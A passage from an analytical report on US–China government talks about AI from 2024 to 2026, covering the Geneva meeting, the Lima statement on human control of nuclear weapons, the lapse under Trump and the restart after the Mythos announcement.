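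These lists do not fully settle the matter, because a science ministry can send an engineer or someone from its international office, and Commerce may have sent people who knew how to test a model. But MacCarthy and Schonander describe the Chinese delegation as though only the foreign ministry and the party attended, and both governments say otherwise. That impression may come from the press briefing, after which Breaking Defense named only the foreign ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission among the Chinese bodies expected to attend.

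According to a Project Syndicate commentary, both leaders of the American delegation worked mainly on technology rather than relations with China, while Beijing put the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania in charge. The commentary concludes that for China the talks were "first and foremost about US-China relations" and only secondarily about governing AI. It also says the meeting made room for "agencies that actually govern AI", which contradicts the broader claim of a mismatch between the delegations.

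Military uses of AI are also unlikely to have been the main subject. Neither readout mentions them, neither list includes a defence ministry, and the White House had announced talks on advanced AI systems in general. The participants remember an argument about runaway AI and export controls. Military AI probably did come up, since the Americans had said they would complain about China's use of it and had not ruled out discussing nuclear weapons. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, notes that earlier that month a State Department official had urged China to match the American commitment to human control of nuclear weapons.

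MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that both governments send technical experts along with senior officials to future talks. That may be good advice, but it would probably not have kept the Geneva talks focused on AI risk. Xi had raised export controls with Biden in person at Woodside, and Center describes the Chinese approach as a choice. A Chinese delegation with more engineers would presumably have had the same instructions.

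### The case for the meeting and the case against

Those who valued the meeting mostly argued that it was a beginning. RSIS thought that simply sharing views was a positive sign when relations were so tense, and that the talks set a precedent for later ones that could reduce the risk of miscommunication. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that the session "didn't produce any significant results" but calls it an important step. He writes that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work, though he does not list them.

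This goes further than either readout. It is hard to reconcile with the memory of an abrupt disappointment, unless the Chinese officials acknowledged some risks, such as misuse by criminals or terrorists, but dismissed loss of control. That is plausible, but Sullivan does not say whether it happened.

Some Chinese commentators also saw value in the meeting. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Sun (2026) calls Geneva a "cautious but meaningful step". He also says the meeting made AI a standing item in dialogue between the two governments. This is too generous, because the talks did not resume in the next two years.

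Before Geneva, the Americans had not known which Chinese body would take the lead on AI abroad. The meeting showed that, at least for talks with the United States, it was Yang Tao's department at the foreign ministry. The Americans also learned that China did not share their main fear. That was disappointing, but it would have helped an official predict how Beijing would read a warning about an out-of-control AI system.

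Critics say that nothing came of the talks. Geopolitechs saw "very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome". A Project Syndicate commentary described both governments as paying "lip service" to dialogue, partly because they wanted the rest of the world to see them talking. The Americans had set such low expectations that the lack of a deliverable proves little by itself, but the two governments also failed to agree on an agenda, and according to Center, agreeing on one was the reason for meeting.

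Observers were already divided over whether an emergency line should be the next step. China-US Focus called an AI incident hotline "of questionable value" because of problems with earlier US–China crisis links. It saw more promise in meetings of non-government experts, who had already simulated conflicts involving AI. Project Syndicate's commentary also favoured unofficial talks, but it cited the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis and argued that American and Chinese leaders had ample grounds to set up their own. The record of unanswered calls is a good reason not to depend on such a line, but one could still be useful, since China took the call in 2020 when it was worried enough.

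Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Associated Press at the time that the "real verdict" would be whether the talks continued, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. This is a fair standard, since the meeting's defenders saw it as a precedent. Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said on June 6 that Washington wanted to continue the talks, according to China-US Focus. In further talks, the two governments could, for example, tell each other how they were aligning advanced AI systems with human values.

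### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In 2024, the US and China each co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI. Before the delegations met in Geneva, the Assembly had adopted the American resolution, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development, without a vote. The Chinese resolution followed in the summer, while a second bilateral meeting was still pending. It called for international cooperation on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI.

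In its readout from Geneva, the White House spoke of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, of sustainable development and of building global consensus "on that basis". It was repeating language from the first resolution, which the General Assembly had just approved. The United States was therefore willing to use the UN to spread its own principles, even though it did not want the UN to run AI governance as Beijing proposed.

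China's resolution implicitly criticized American export controls. Project Syndicate's commentary describes the resolution's aim as helping developing countries pursue AI in a "non-discriminatory" environment, and Beijing regards the controls as discrimination. The United States could still sponsor the resolution without changing its controls, because General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments.

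Cooperating on the UN resolutions was easier for the two governments than the Geneva talks. Diplomats could agree on general principles without revealing anything about their own countries' systems, and both countries improved their standing with developing countries. But the resolutions set goals for all UN members and gave the two governments no new way to contact each other.

### The second round

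Sullivan went to China in late August 2024, his first visit there as national security adviser. He spent two days with Wang Yi, then met Xi and General Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. The two governments again described the outcome on AI differently.

The Chinese text is firmer than the American ones about a second round of government talks on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) lists a second round "at an appropriate time" among the arrangements on which the two sides "agreed". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) says only that the same discussions covered "progress and next steps" on the Woodside commitments, including AI safety and risk, and does not mention a second round.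 Nor does the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), which says that the two men discussed carrying out those commitments further.

Sullivan went slightly further than the written American texts, saying in the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024) that the talks had covered "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks". Both governments publicly said that they had discussed a second round, but only China said that they had agreed to hold one, and neither set a date. At Woodside, China had also been clearer than the United States about holding talks.

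The same documents present military contact as more urgent. Both readouts report plans for a conversation between theatre commanders, "in the near future" according to the American text, and Sullivan told reporters that "there will be a call". When a Chinese journalist asked what the administration still hoped to achieve before January, Sullivan named counternarcotics and military communication. He did not mention AI, except perhaps as one of the "other issues".

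The United States and China did not hold a second official AI dialogue while Biden was in office. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US Should Jointly Advance AI Safety"), Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes that the two countries had no formal talks on AI in the two years after the May 2024 meeting. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* likewise describes a "two year freeze" in direct engagement on AI safety. By Toner's test, the Geneva talks had failed. The two governments did keep negotiating over a single sentence about nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi took up in Lima in November 2024.

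## The Lima statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for 90 minutes in Lima on November 16, 2024, alongside the APEC summit. It was their last meeting before Trump took office in January. Both governments reported that the presidents had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before. The presidents signed nothing. Their statement covers much less of nuclear command than the promise Washington had asked Beijing to match, and it gave neither government a new way to contact the other.

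### The two texts

According to the White House readout, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The same wording appears in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), dated November 17.

The English of the nuclear clause is identical in the American and Chinese versions from "affirmed" onwards. The passage that follows, on military AI in general, differs slightly. In the American version the leaders stressed the need to "consider carefully the potential risks", and in the Chinese version to "seriously consider potential risks". These look like two translations of one agreed sentence. Officials may therefore have agreed on the exact English wording of the nuclear clause, though a Chinese translator could also have copied it from the American readout.

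The clause does not mention AI, though both texts put it straight after a passage on the AI talks, the two UN resolutions and the risks of AI systems. Taken literally, it would also exclude older automatic launch systems such as the Soviet "Dead Hand", which the Washington Times describes as able to fire long-range missiles by itself if the country's leaders are dead or incapacitated. Sullivan nevertheless presented the clause to reporters as a step on AI safety, and the press reported it that way.

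These parallel summaries are not a signed joint text, so they create no legal duty. They do not define human control or set up any procedure for inspection or complaint. Even as a political promise the clause is rather personal, since in both versions the two presidents, not their governments, affirm the need for human control, and one of them was about to leave office. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan said the point would appear "as an agreement in our readout", but the readout uses the verb "affirmed". The loose form may have suited the White House. Breaking Defense had pointed out in 2023 that US law arguably bars a president from making, without Congress, the kind of pledge then rumoured for Woodside.

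The match between the two texts still has some political weight. A Chinese official who rejected human control of nuclear decisions would have to contradict his own ministry, which lists the clause among the "common understandings achieved at the Lima meeting". After Woodside and Geneva, by contrast, each government had described the AI talks in its own way and could later say that it had never accepted the other's description.

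The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, saw signs of reluctance in the main Chinese readout because the equivalent line came in the last sentence of the main body. Placement is weak evidence, particularly since the spokesperson's overview, a separate document, put the clause among the results of the meeting. China's earlier record is a better reason to suspect reluctance.

### A promise from three Western governments

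The principle of human control over nuclear weapons began as a Western one. In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In it, they said they would keep people in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". They called this a long-standing policy and did not mention AI. They separately offered to work on secure communication channels between the capitals of the nuclear-weapon states, for use "including in a crisis".

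A year later, Sullivan tried to extend both ideas to China and Russia. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, Sullivan (2023) proposed steps for the P5, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. He proposed that they start by notifying one another of missile launches. Further steps could include a "human-in-the-loop" for the command, control and use of nuclear weapons, and crisis communication channels among the five capitals. He admitted that China had not been willing to discuss nuclear stability separately from its other disputes with the United States. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* described early success as unlikely.

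The November 2023 Woodside summit produced no pledge, and the United States had just dropped the nuclear clause from its declaration on military AI. On May 2, 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the promise of the three Western governments. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," he told reporters, according to Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*. The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes* reports that he thought such a statement from the P5 as a group would be very welcome.

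Sources disagree about whether the Americans repeated the request in Geneva twelve days later. The Washington Times reported in June that China had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces at those talks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt write in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, a Reuters report from Lima, that the talks "are not believed" to have touched on nuclear decision-making, but they do not say who believed this. The Washington Times account is more likely, because the newspaper was covering a public appearance by Tarun Chhabra, one of the American leaders in Geneva, who raised the nuclear question when asked about the talks. But it does not quote him on what the Chinese delegation said, so "rejected" may be too strong.

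At the same event, Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell was more hopeful. He said China did not want to discuss limits on its growing arsenal but might discuss other nuclear issues, including AI. He thought both countries understood "on some level" the challenges that AI posed to nuclear command. The Lima statement proved him right five months later, although China had broken off the arms control talks in between.

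### From Seoul to Lima

China did not take the opportunity to endorse the principle in September 2024, when governments at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), hosted by South Korea, adopted a "Blueprint for Action" that was not legally binding. According to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024), the blueprint called it essential to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions... concerning nuclear weapons employment". This wording is close to the Western formula of 2022.

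Of the 96 countries that attended the Seoul summit, 61 endorsed the blueprint, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*. China was among 30 that did not. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* reports that China had endorsed a more modest "call to action" at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023.

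Beijing did not present its decision as opposition to human control. The foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China wanted countries to reach consensus on military AI through dialogue and to build an "open, just and effective mechanism" for governing it. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, complained that foreign media had "hyped" China's decision not to endorse the blueprint. The blueprint covered military AI as a whole, so China may have objected to another part of it, or to endorsing a document that the United States and its allies had done much to promote.

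Two months later, Xi joined Biden in affirming the principle of human control. In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing's position had changed since Seoul, and how. Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese. When another reporter asked about the negotiations, he answered, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," and left the journalists to "fill in the gaps".

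In a January 2026 essay on AI risk, Sullivan writes that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. That means talks on it began before the Woodside summit or close to it, which fits the American hopes leaked to the press just before that summit. He gives two reasons for the delay: Chinese officials are sceptical of any American proposal to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington would "open daylight" between Beijing and Moscow.

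Neither he nor any Chinese official seems to have described the drafts or said what each side conceded. Sullivan was to keep discussing the question with Wang Yi after Woodside, so the two men or their staffs probably worked out the wording.

The Lima statement's narrower wording may explain China's apparent change of mind. The earlier US commitment and the text endorsed in Seoul called for human control over all the important actions around a nuclear decision, while in Lima the presidents affirmed human control only over the decision itself.

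| Text | Whose commitment | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| Western working paper, July 2022 | France, the United Kingdom, the United States | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | 61 countries, not China | "All actions" concerning nuclear use, in AFP's shortened quotation |
| US framework on AI in national security, October 2024 | US government agencies | Actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use |
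| Lima statement, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |

The American framework in the table, which the White House published on October 24, three weeks before Lima, shows that Washington was still interested in the wider version. It bans federal agencies from using AI to remove the human from those actions and allows no waivers (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). The United States probably accepted less from China than it had just required of itself. If so, Beijing did not have to abandon its position at Seoul, because it never endorsed the wording offered there.

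The setting may also have helped, because in Lima Xi could make the statement beside the American president instead of endorsing a document with dozens of other governments. According to the Chinese overview, Xi also wanted to show that he was ready to work with Biden's successor. Neither point explains why China could not have said the same thing at Woodside.

### What the clause leaves out

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an article in Arms Control Today, retired US Air Force lieutenant general Shanahan (2025) describes the decision to use a nuclear weapon as the end of a long process, although people often picture it as a single decision by a head of state. American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions, and the Lima clause clearly covers only part of one.

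| Function | What it involves | Covered by the Lima clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying and maintaining nuclear forces | No |
| Planning | Preparing and changing plans for using the weapons | No |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events | No |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation about using the weapons | Only the decision itself |
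| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to launch, stop, destroy or disable | Not expressly |

China may organise its command differently, but any nuclear state has to watch for an attack, prepare options, choose among them and send the order. AI could affect each of these steps while a person still made the choice.

Under a policy of launching on warning, before enemy missiles land, leaders may have only minutes to decide. Suppose early-warning software sorting satellite data mistook a space launch for an attack, and a president trusted it and ordered a strike. The order would comply with the Lima clause because the president would have made the decision personally. Shanahan worries here about automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, which he expects to be worse when people are short of time and under extreme stress.

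Target selection is part of planning. A program that ranked targets or drafted strike options would determine the leader's options. AI might also help one side find the other's missile submarines and mobile launchers, the forces most likely to survive a first strike. A government that feared losing them would have more reason to strike early, even with people in control throughout. The Washington Times reports that Chinese military writers also worry that AI could weaken their country's nuclear forces in this way.

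The boundaries of decision support are harder to draw, because much of it happens outside the nuclear forces. An analyst might use a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT) to summarise intelligence for an unrelated purpose, and the summary might later be used in a nuclear assessment. Shanahan considered the models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for that work. He is more concerned that leaders might not know AI had been used, so he wants US officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

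The last step is communication. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications. The Lima clause does not cover whether software may route, delay or carry out an order once a person has given it. It also does not cover deception, such as an enemy's faked video of a leader making a statement during a crisis.

These are mostly forecasts. When Shanahan wrote in September 2025, he knew of no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications or formal decision procedures, and he describes no case in which AI had misled a nuclear command. But he expects AI to enter these systems over the next decade, and thinks its use in neighbouring systems is "all but certain". His best evidence about intentions comes from General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of US nuclear forces, who told a Senate subcommittee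 in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to people. That plan is consistent with what Biden and Xi affirmed, since they left this use of AI open.

The wider Western formula would help, though less than it first appears, because it requires human control and involvement in critical actions but still allows AI. An officer who approved a computer's warning within seconds would arguably satisfy it. Governments have reasons to avoid a full ban, because better detection through AI might also catch a false alarm. Shanahan lists more reliable early warning and safer warheads among the possible benefits. He asks for a detailed study of where AI influences nuclear decisions, followed by limits or prohibitions where the danger justifies them. That would be hard to fit into a one-sentence statement by two presidents.

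### Whether the statement was worth having

The sceptical case is that neither government was planning to let a machine decide on nuclear war, so neither gave anything up by promising not to. Sullivan conceded much of this in Lima, where he said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing over control to a machine.

MacCarthy and Schonander make a version of this argument, although they approve of the statement. They argue that each country wanted to keep people in charge for its own reasons, so neither's restraint depended on the other's, and that the negotiation was about "the timing and context of the announcement, not the adherence to the policy". They suggest the two governments might reach other understandings on AI in the same way, without trading concessions.

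This is probably right about the policies themselves. Washington had adopted its position in 2022 and would have kept it whatever China said, and no public evidence suggests that Beijing gave up a plan for automated launch. But in the negotiation, the two governments very likely disagreed about the scope of the promise as well as its timing and context. Otherwise it is hard to see why the United States would have accepted such a short clause three weeks after issuing a much broader rule for its own agencies.

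A government can also follow a policy for years and refuse to announce it, so China's concession in Lima was to state its position publicly. NPR reported in *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (MPR News, 2024) that China had never made such a statement before. If Sullivan is right about Russia, Beijing also accepted some awkwardness with Moscow. He admits that the result may look like "low-hanging fruit", but says that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing". He led the American effort and has an interest in its reputation, though the refusals at Woodside and Seoul support his claim that agreement was hard to reach.

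The statement came sooner than some had expected. After Woodside, Lawfare had predicted that the two countries might take "a while" to reach a shared view, because trust was so low and verification so hard. They agreed on a shared sentence after twelve months by leaving verification out. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a person or a program makes a launch decision, so each government has to take the other's word. The reassurance may still have some value. Shanahan argues that merely believing that a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilising, and a public denial from the rival's president is at least some evidence against that belief.

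Sullivan mainly defended the statement by arguing that the two countries had to "start somewhere" and could build on basic principles. He classed it as nuclear risk reduction, which aims to prevent mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He saw the long-term danger as two nuclear powers with advanced AI being able to agree on almost nothing in either field. Shanahan also calls the statement an important beginning, but only an opening move.

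At first, the two governments did very little to build on the Lima statement. Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported on the day of the statement that it was unclear whether any talks or action would follow. An early opportunity came on December 4, when China chaired a meeting of P5 experts on nuclear doctrines in Dubai. China's announcement, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *P5 Conferences* (2026), describes the discussion as candid and useful for avoiding misunderstanding. It does not mention AI or human control, although this was the group in which Sullivan and Dean had wanted to establish the principle. In 2026, the two governments reached a further understanding, on military decisions.

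### A restraint and not a channel

The Lima statement is about what each side will not do, and it gives neither government a way to ask or answer questions during an alarm. If an American warning centre detected what looked like a Chinese launch, and officials suspected a software fault on either side, they would want to know whether China had fired anything and whether anybody had ordered it. From the statement, they would know only that Xi had once agreed that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. To learn more, they would have to use the defence telephone link or the leaders' line, which may be no more reliable than they have been in the past.

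The Lima statement supplies none of the six parts of a working channel. It names no contact point, defines no trigger, and does not require either government to tell the other about a false alarm or explain how it keeps people in control of nuclear weapons. Its one practical advantage is that each government can keep people in control even if the other doesn't answer its calls.

American officials had treated human control of nuclear weapons and crisis communication as separate issues since the Western paper of 2022. At the arms control talks of November 2023, the United States proposed a crisis hotline to China, along with launch notifications and measures to avoid incidents in space. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that by the following May, China had given no "substantive response" and had declined another meeting. The White House had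 sought both a commitment to human control and a crisis channel, but by November 2024 it had obtained only the commitment.

Chhabra said in June 2024 that the AI talks were a place to exchange views on risk and "then to have a channel open, if and when that becomes useful and needed". This is closer to a crisis channel than anything in the Geneva readouts, but he was expressing a hope about talks that had been held only once, and the presidents did not take up the idea in Lima. Neither government's account of the meeting lists a channel for AI. The American readout ends by calling for continued use of "diplomatic, military, law enforcement, commercial, and financial channels", and the Chinese overview praises the existing dialogues on military relations, trade and finance.

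At the meeting, Biden pressed for military communication to continue through the presidential transition. Reporters asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out what the two leaders had discussed, including the understanding on AI. "No, obviously not," he said, adding that the new administration would make its own decisions.

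## How the talks lapsed in 2025 and restarted in May 2026

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the United States and China held no official meeting on AI that year. Neither government seems to have announced an end to the talks. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart them. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security holes that the company would not release it to the public.

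### A year without talks

During the presidential transition, Sullivan advised Trump's team to continue the dialogue. He told the Los Angeles Times that the new administration was "far more laissez-faire" about AI and that its officials "didn't seem particularly interested". Sullivan was defending his own project, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* similarly reports that many people expected Trump to revive the talks, but his government stayed "relatively lukewarm" and the two countries mostly bargained over chip exports and computing power.

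China announced its August 2022 break in contacts and gave reasons, but the AI dialogue had no schedule, so it could lapse without either government having to explain why.

In public, the administration described AI as a race. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, called the competition with China "fierce" (Mitchell, 2026, *AI Race May Be on the Docket for Trump's Meeting With Xi*). In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called on the government to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It also encouraged American companies to release open models, which anyone can download and modify, because of their "geostrategic value".

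A few days later, at a conference in Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Both governments were courting other countries, and neither initiative gave them a new way to talk to each other. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) expected Trump's hostility to global AI governance to increase China's influence in international organisations, though it might also make those organisations matter less.

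Unofficial contacts continued. In October 2025, American and Chinese participants in a dialogue on the digital economy agreed on a joint text, which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) published. They wrote that Trump had generally kept Biden's policies in this field, including the limits on selling some advanced AI chips to China. Those limits had been Beijing's main complaint at the Geneva meeting, and it no longer had that forum for raising them.

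### What Xi offered in Busan

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. According to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), published by China's Foreign Ministry, Xi saw "good potential" for the two countries to work together on AI. He listed AI with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, and said the "competent departments" should strengthen their dialogue.

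This was a vague opening for talks. Xi did not refer to the Geneva talks or to any danger from AI. The Chinese text attributes the remark to him alone, while it reports that both presidents agreed to more cooperation in "economic, trade, energy and other fields". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) is about trade, with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies.

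The Busan meeting did create an occasion for restarting the talks. Trump said there that he looked forward to visiting China early the next year, so the two leaders were likely to meet in 2026 whatever happened in AI.

### The effect of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on April 7, 2026, and said the model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software. An attacker who learns of such a flaw before the software's maker does can use it to break into systems before a fix exists. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their systems first. By July the programme had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. None were Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

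American officials worried particularly about banks. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports fears that criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets. The Treasury was already helping the 11 largest US banks fix their weaknesses and planned to help smaller ones too.

MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement the turning point for the talks. American officials told the Los Angeles Times in May that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions with Beijing about an emergency channel. Sullivan said the administration's lack of interest had "all changed in the past few weeks". Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* describes Mythos as "apparently a gamechanger" for the administration, which was now also considering US government reviews of new models before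 release.

There is less evidence from Beijing, and no Chinese official seems to have publicly given Mythos as a reason for talking. According to the article *MAD problem*, Chinese state media were sceptical at first but later wrote of the model's "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities". In a May 13 essay, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, cited Mythos as an example of how quickly AI was advancing. AI Safety in China, which summarised the essay, adds that such experts do not state official policy.

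Some Chinese experts wanted talks before Mythos became public. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for a revival of the official AI dialogue. In February, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. These appeals and Xi's remark in Busan suggest that Mythos changed minds mainly in Washington. It may also have given Beijing a more practical reason to talk, since Chinese banks and ministries presumably run some of the same faulty software and had no access to the programme to repair it.

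Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave another explanation, saying that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think the discussions would be happening if China led. The American lead cannot explain the timing by itself, because the United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Chinese delegation in Geneva mostly wanted to discuss export controls. But it may explain why an administration that saw AI as a race felt able to hold talks with China.

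Washington may also have slightly eased the old grievance. During the summit, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals and that they were a matter for the Commerce Department. No official on either side has publicly linked the approvals to the AI talks.

### Bessent's protocol and Beijing's dialogue

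On May 6, the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks might restart, with the two governments considering AI for the summit agenda. Reuters relayed the story in *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not verify it. According to Fudan University, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson asked about the reports said only that the two sides were in touch about Trump's visit.

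On May 10, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted "a channel of communication" on AI, like those it had with China on other subjects. The official said the channel's form and degree of formality were "yet to be determined". This was more than American officials had publicly asked for before the Geneva talks, when they promised an exchange of views.

Neither side mentioned the channel in its announcements at the summit. On May 14, while the leaders met in Beijing, CNBC broadcast an interview in which Bessent said that the "two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Five days later, a reporter from China's state broadcaster asked China's foreign ministry about AI at the summit. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that the presidents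 had agreed to "launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". His full reply is in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026).

| | Bessent | Guo |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A "protocol" on best practices | A dialogue between governments |
| Purpose | Keeping powerful models from non-state actors | Promoting AI's development and improving its governance |
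| China's standing | "Substantially behind" the United States | One of "two leading AI powers" |
| Whose rules | "U.S. best practices, U.S. values", for the rest of the world to follow | Not stated |
| First meeting | Possibly within four to eight weeks | No date |
| Emergencies | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The two descriptions can both be true, since officials could use a dialogue to draft a protocol. But Beijing would fulfill its commitment by holding a meeting on almost any aspect of AI, whereas Bessent had promised an agreed set of practices on one problem.

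The written American commitment was also weaker this time. In 2023 the White House included the AI talks in its readout. *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the White House's list of results from Beijing, does not mention AI, though it describes the purposes of a new Board of Trade and a new Board of Investment. Bessent had named the AI protocol, trade and investment as the summit's three most important achievements. Of these, the list omits only the AI protocol.

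Trump was ambivalent about guardrails. When Fox News asked him whether there had been any agreement on them, he replied that the leaders had discussed it. He said it was "a little hard" to agree on them "when we are competing with each other", but added that "we want to have some guardrails". At the end of May, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, who had been in Beijing with Trump, said in Singapore that the two countries had agreed to keep talking about guardrails, according to The Daily Signal's *Hegseth*.

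Guo spoke of launching a dialogue, as if it were the first, and did not mention Geneva or the second round discussed in 2024. The verb may only reflect the translation, since Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to "hold" a dialogue. Still, neither government promised to resume the 2024 agenda.

### Who would speak for each side

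The National Security Council and the State Department had led the US side in Geneva. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent took charge, and he could speak to the president directly. His department knew the banks most exposed to Mythos. It did not run the export controls, which gave him some reason to keep them out of the talks. But other agencies test AI models and trace cyberattacks, so in an emergency Bessent would have had to ask them what had happened before he could tell Beijing anything useful.

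China had a similar problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government had a single institution that could evaluate models and coordinate diplomacy, and that also had authority over national security and knowledge of industrial policy. On this view, even willing governments would struggle to hold a productive meeting, because different offices hold the knowledge and the authority.

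Beijing had not named a lead when the Wall Street Journal first reported the plans. According to a second-hand summary by Aesop Academy (2026), Liao Min, a vice finance minister, had taken part in preliminary discussions. He would be a natural counterpart for an American treasury official, but not an obvious choice to discuss dangerous software. By July, MacCarthy and Schonander were reporting a rumour that China might send Cai Qi instead. Cai is a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's small top leadership group, and had sat with Xi in Busan.

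The choice between Cai and Liao would matter a good deal for a crisis channel, because Cai is part of the leadership that decides how to respond, while Liao would presumably have to wait for instructions. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, warned that a senior figure would help only if both sides also brought people who understood AI, cyber operations and intelligence.

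### Non-state actors as a shared threat

In Geneva, the Americans had complained about China's misuse of AI. By 2026, Bessent was proposing to talk about criminals and terrorists who might attack either country, a danger Chinese officials could discuss without admitting fault. Sullivan had already argued in January, before Mythos, that terrorists could use AI to attack power grids and other infrastructure or to make new biological weapons, and that this threatened both countries.

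A serious effort to address the shared threat by keeping powerful models away from non-state actors could lead to American pressure on China's AI companies, which release almost all their models openly. Once a developer has published a model this way, it cannot stop criminals from downloading it. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see such pressure as a hidden attempt to hold back its industry. They also point out that Washington itself had no limits on open models and had just spent a year encouraging them.

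Some American officials may also have had Chinese companies in mind. In April, the White House's science and technology office had accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training cheaper models on the American models' answers to copy much of their ability. The office said these actors deliberately removed safety protections in the process, but it did not accuse the Chinese government of approving. An American negotiator could reasonably call such a company a non-state actor that had obtained a model, though a Chinese negotiator might call it a competitor.

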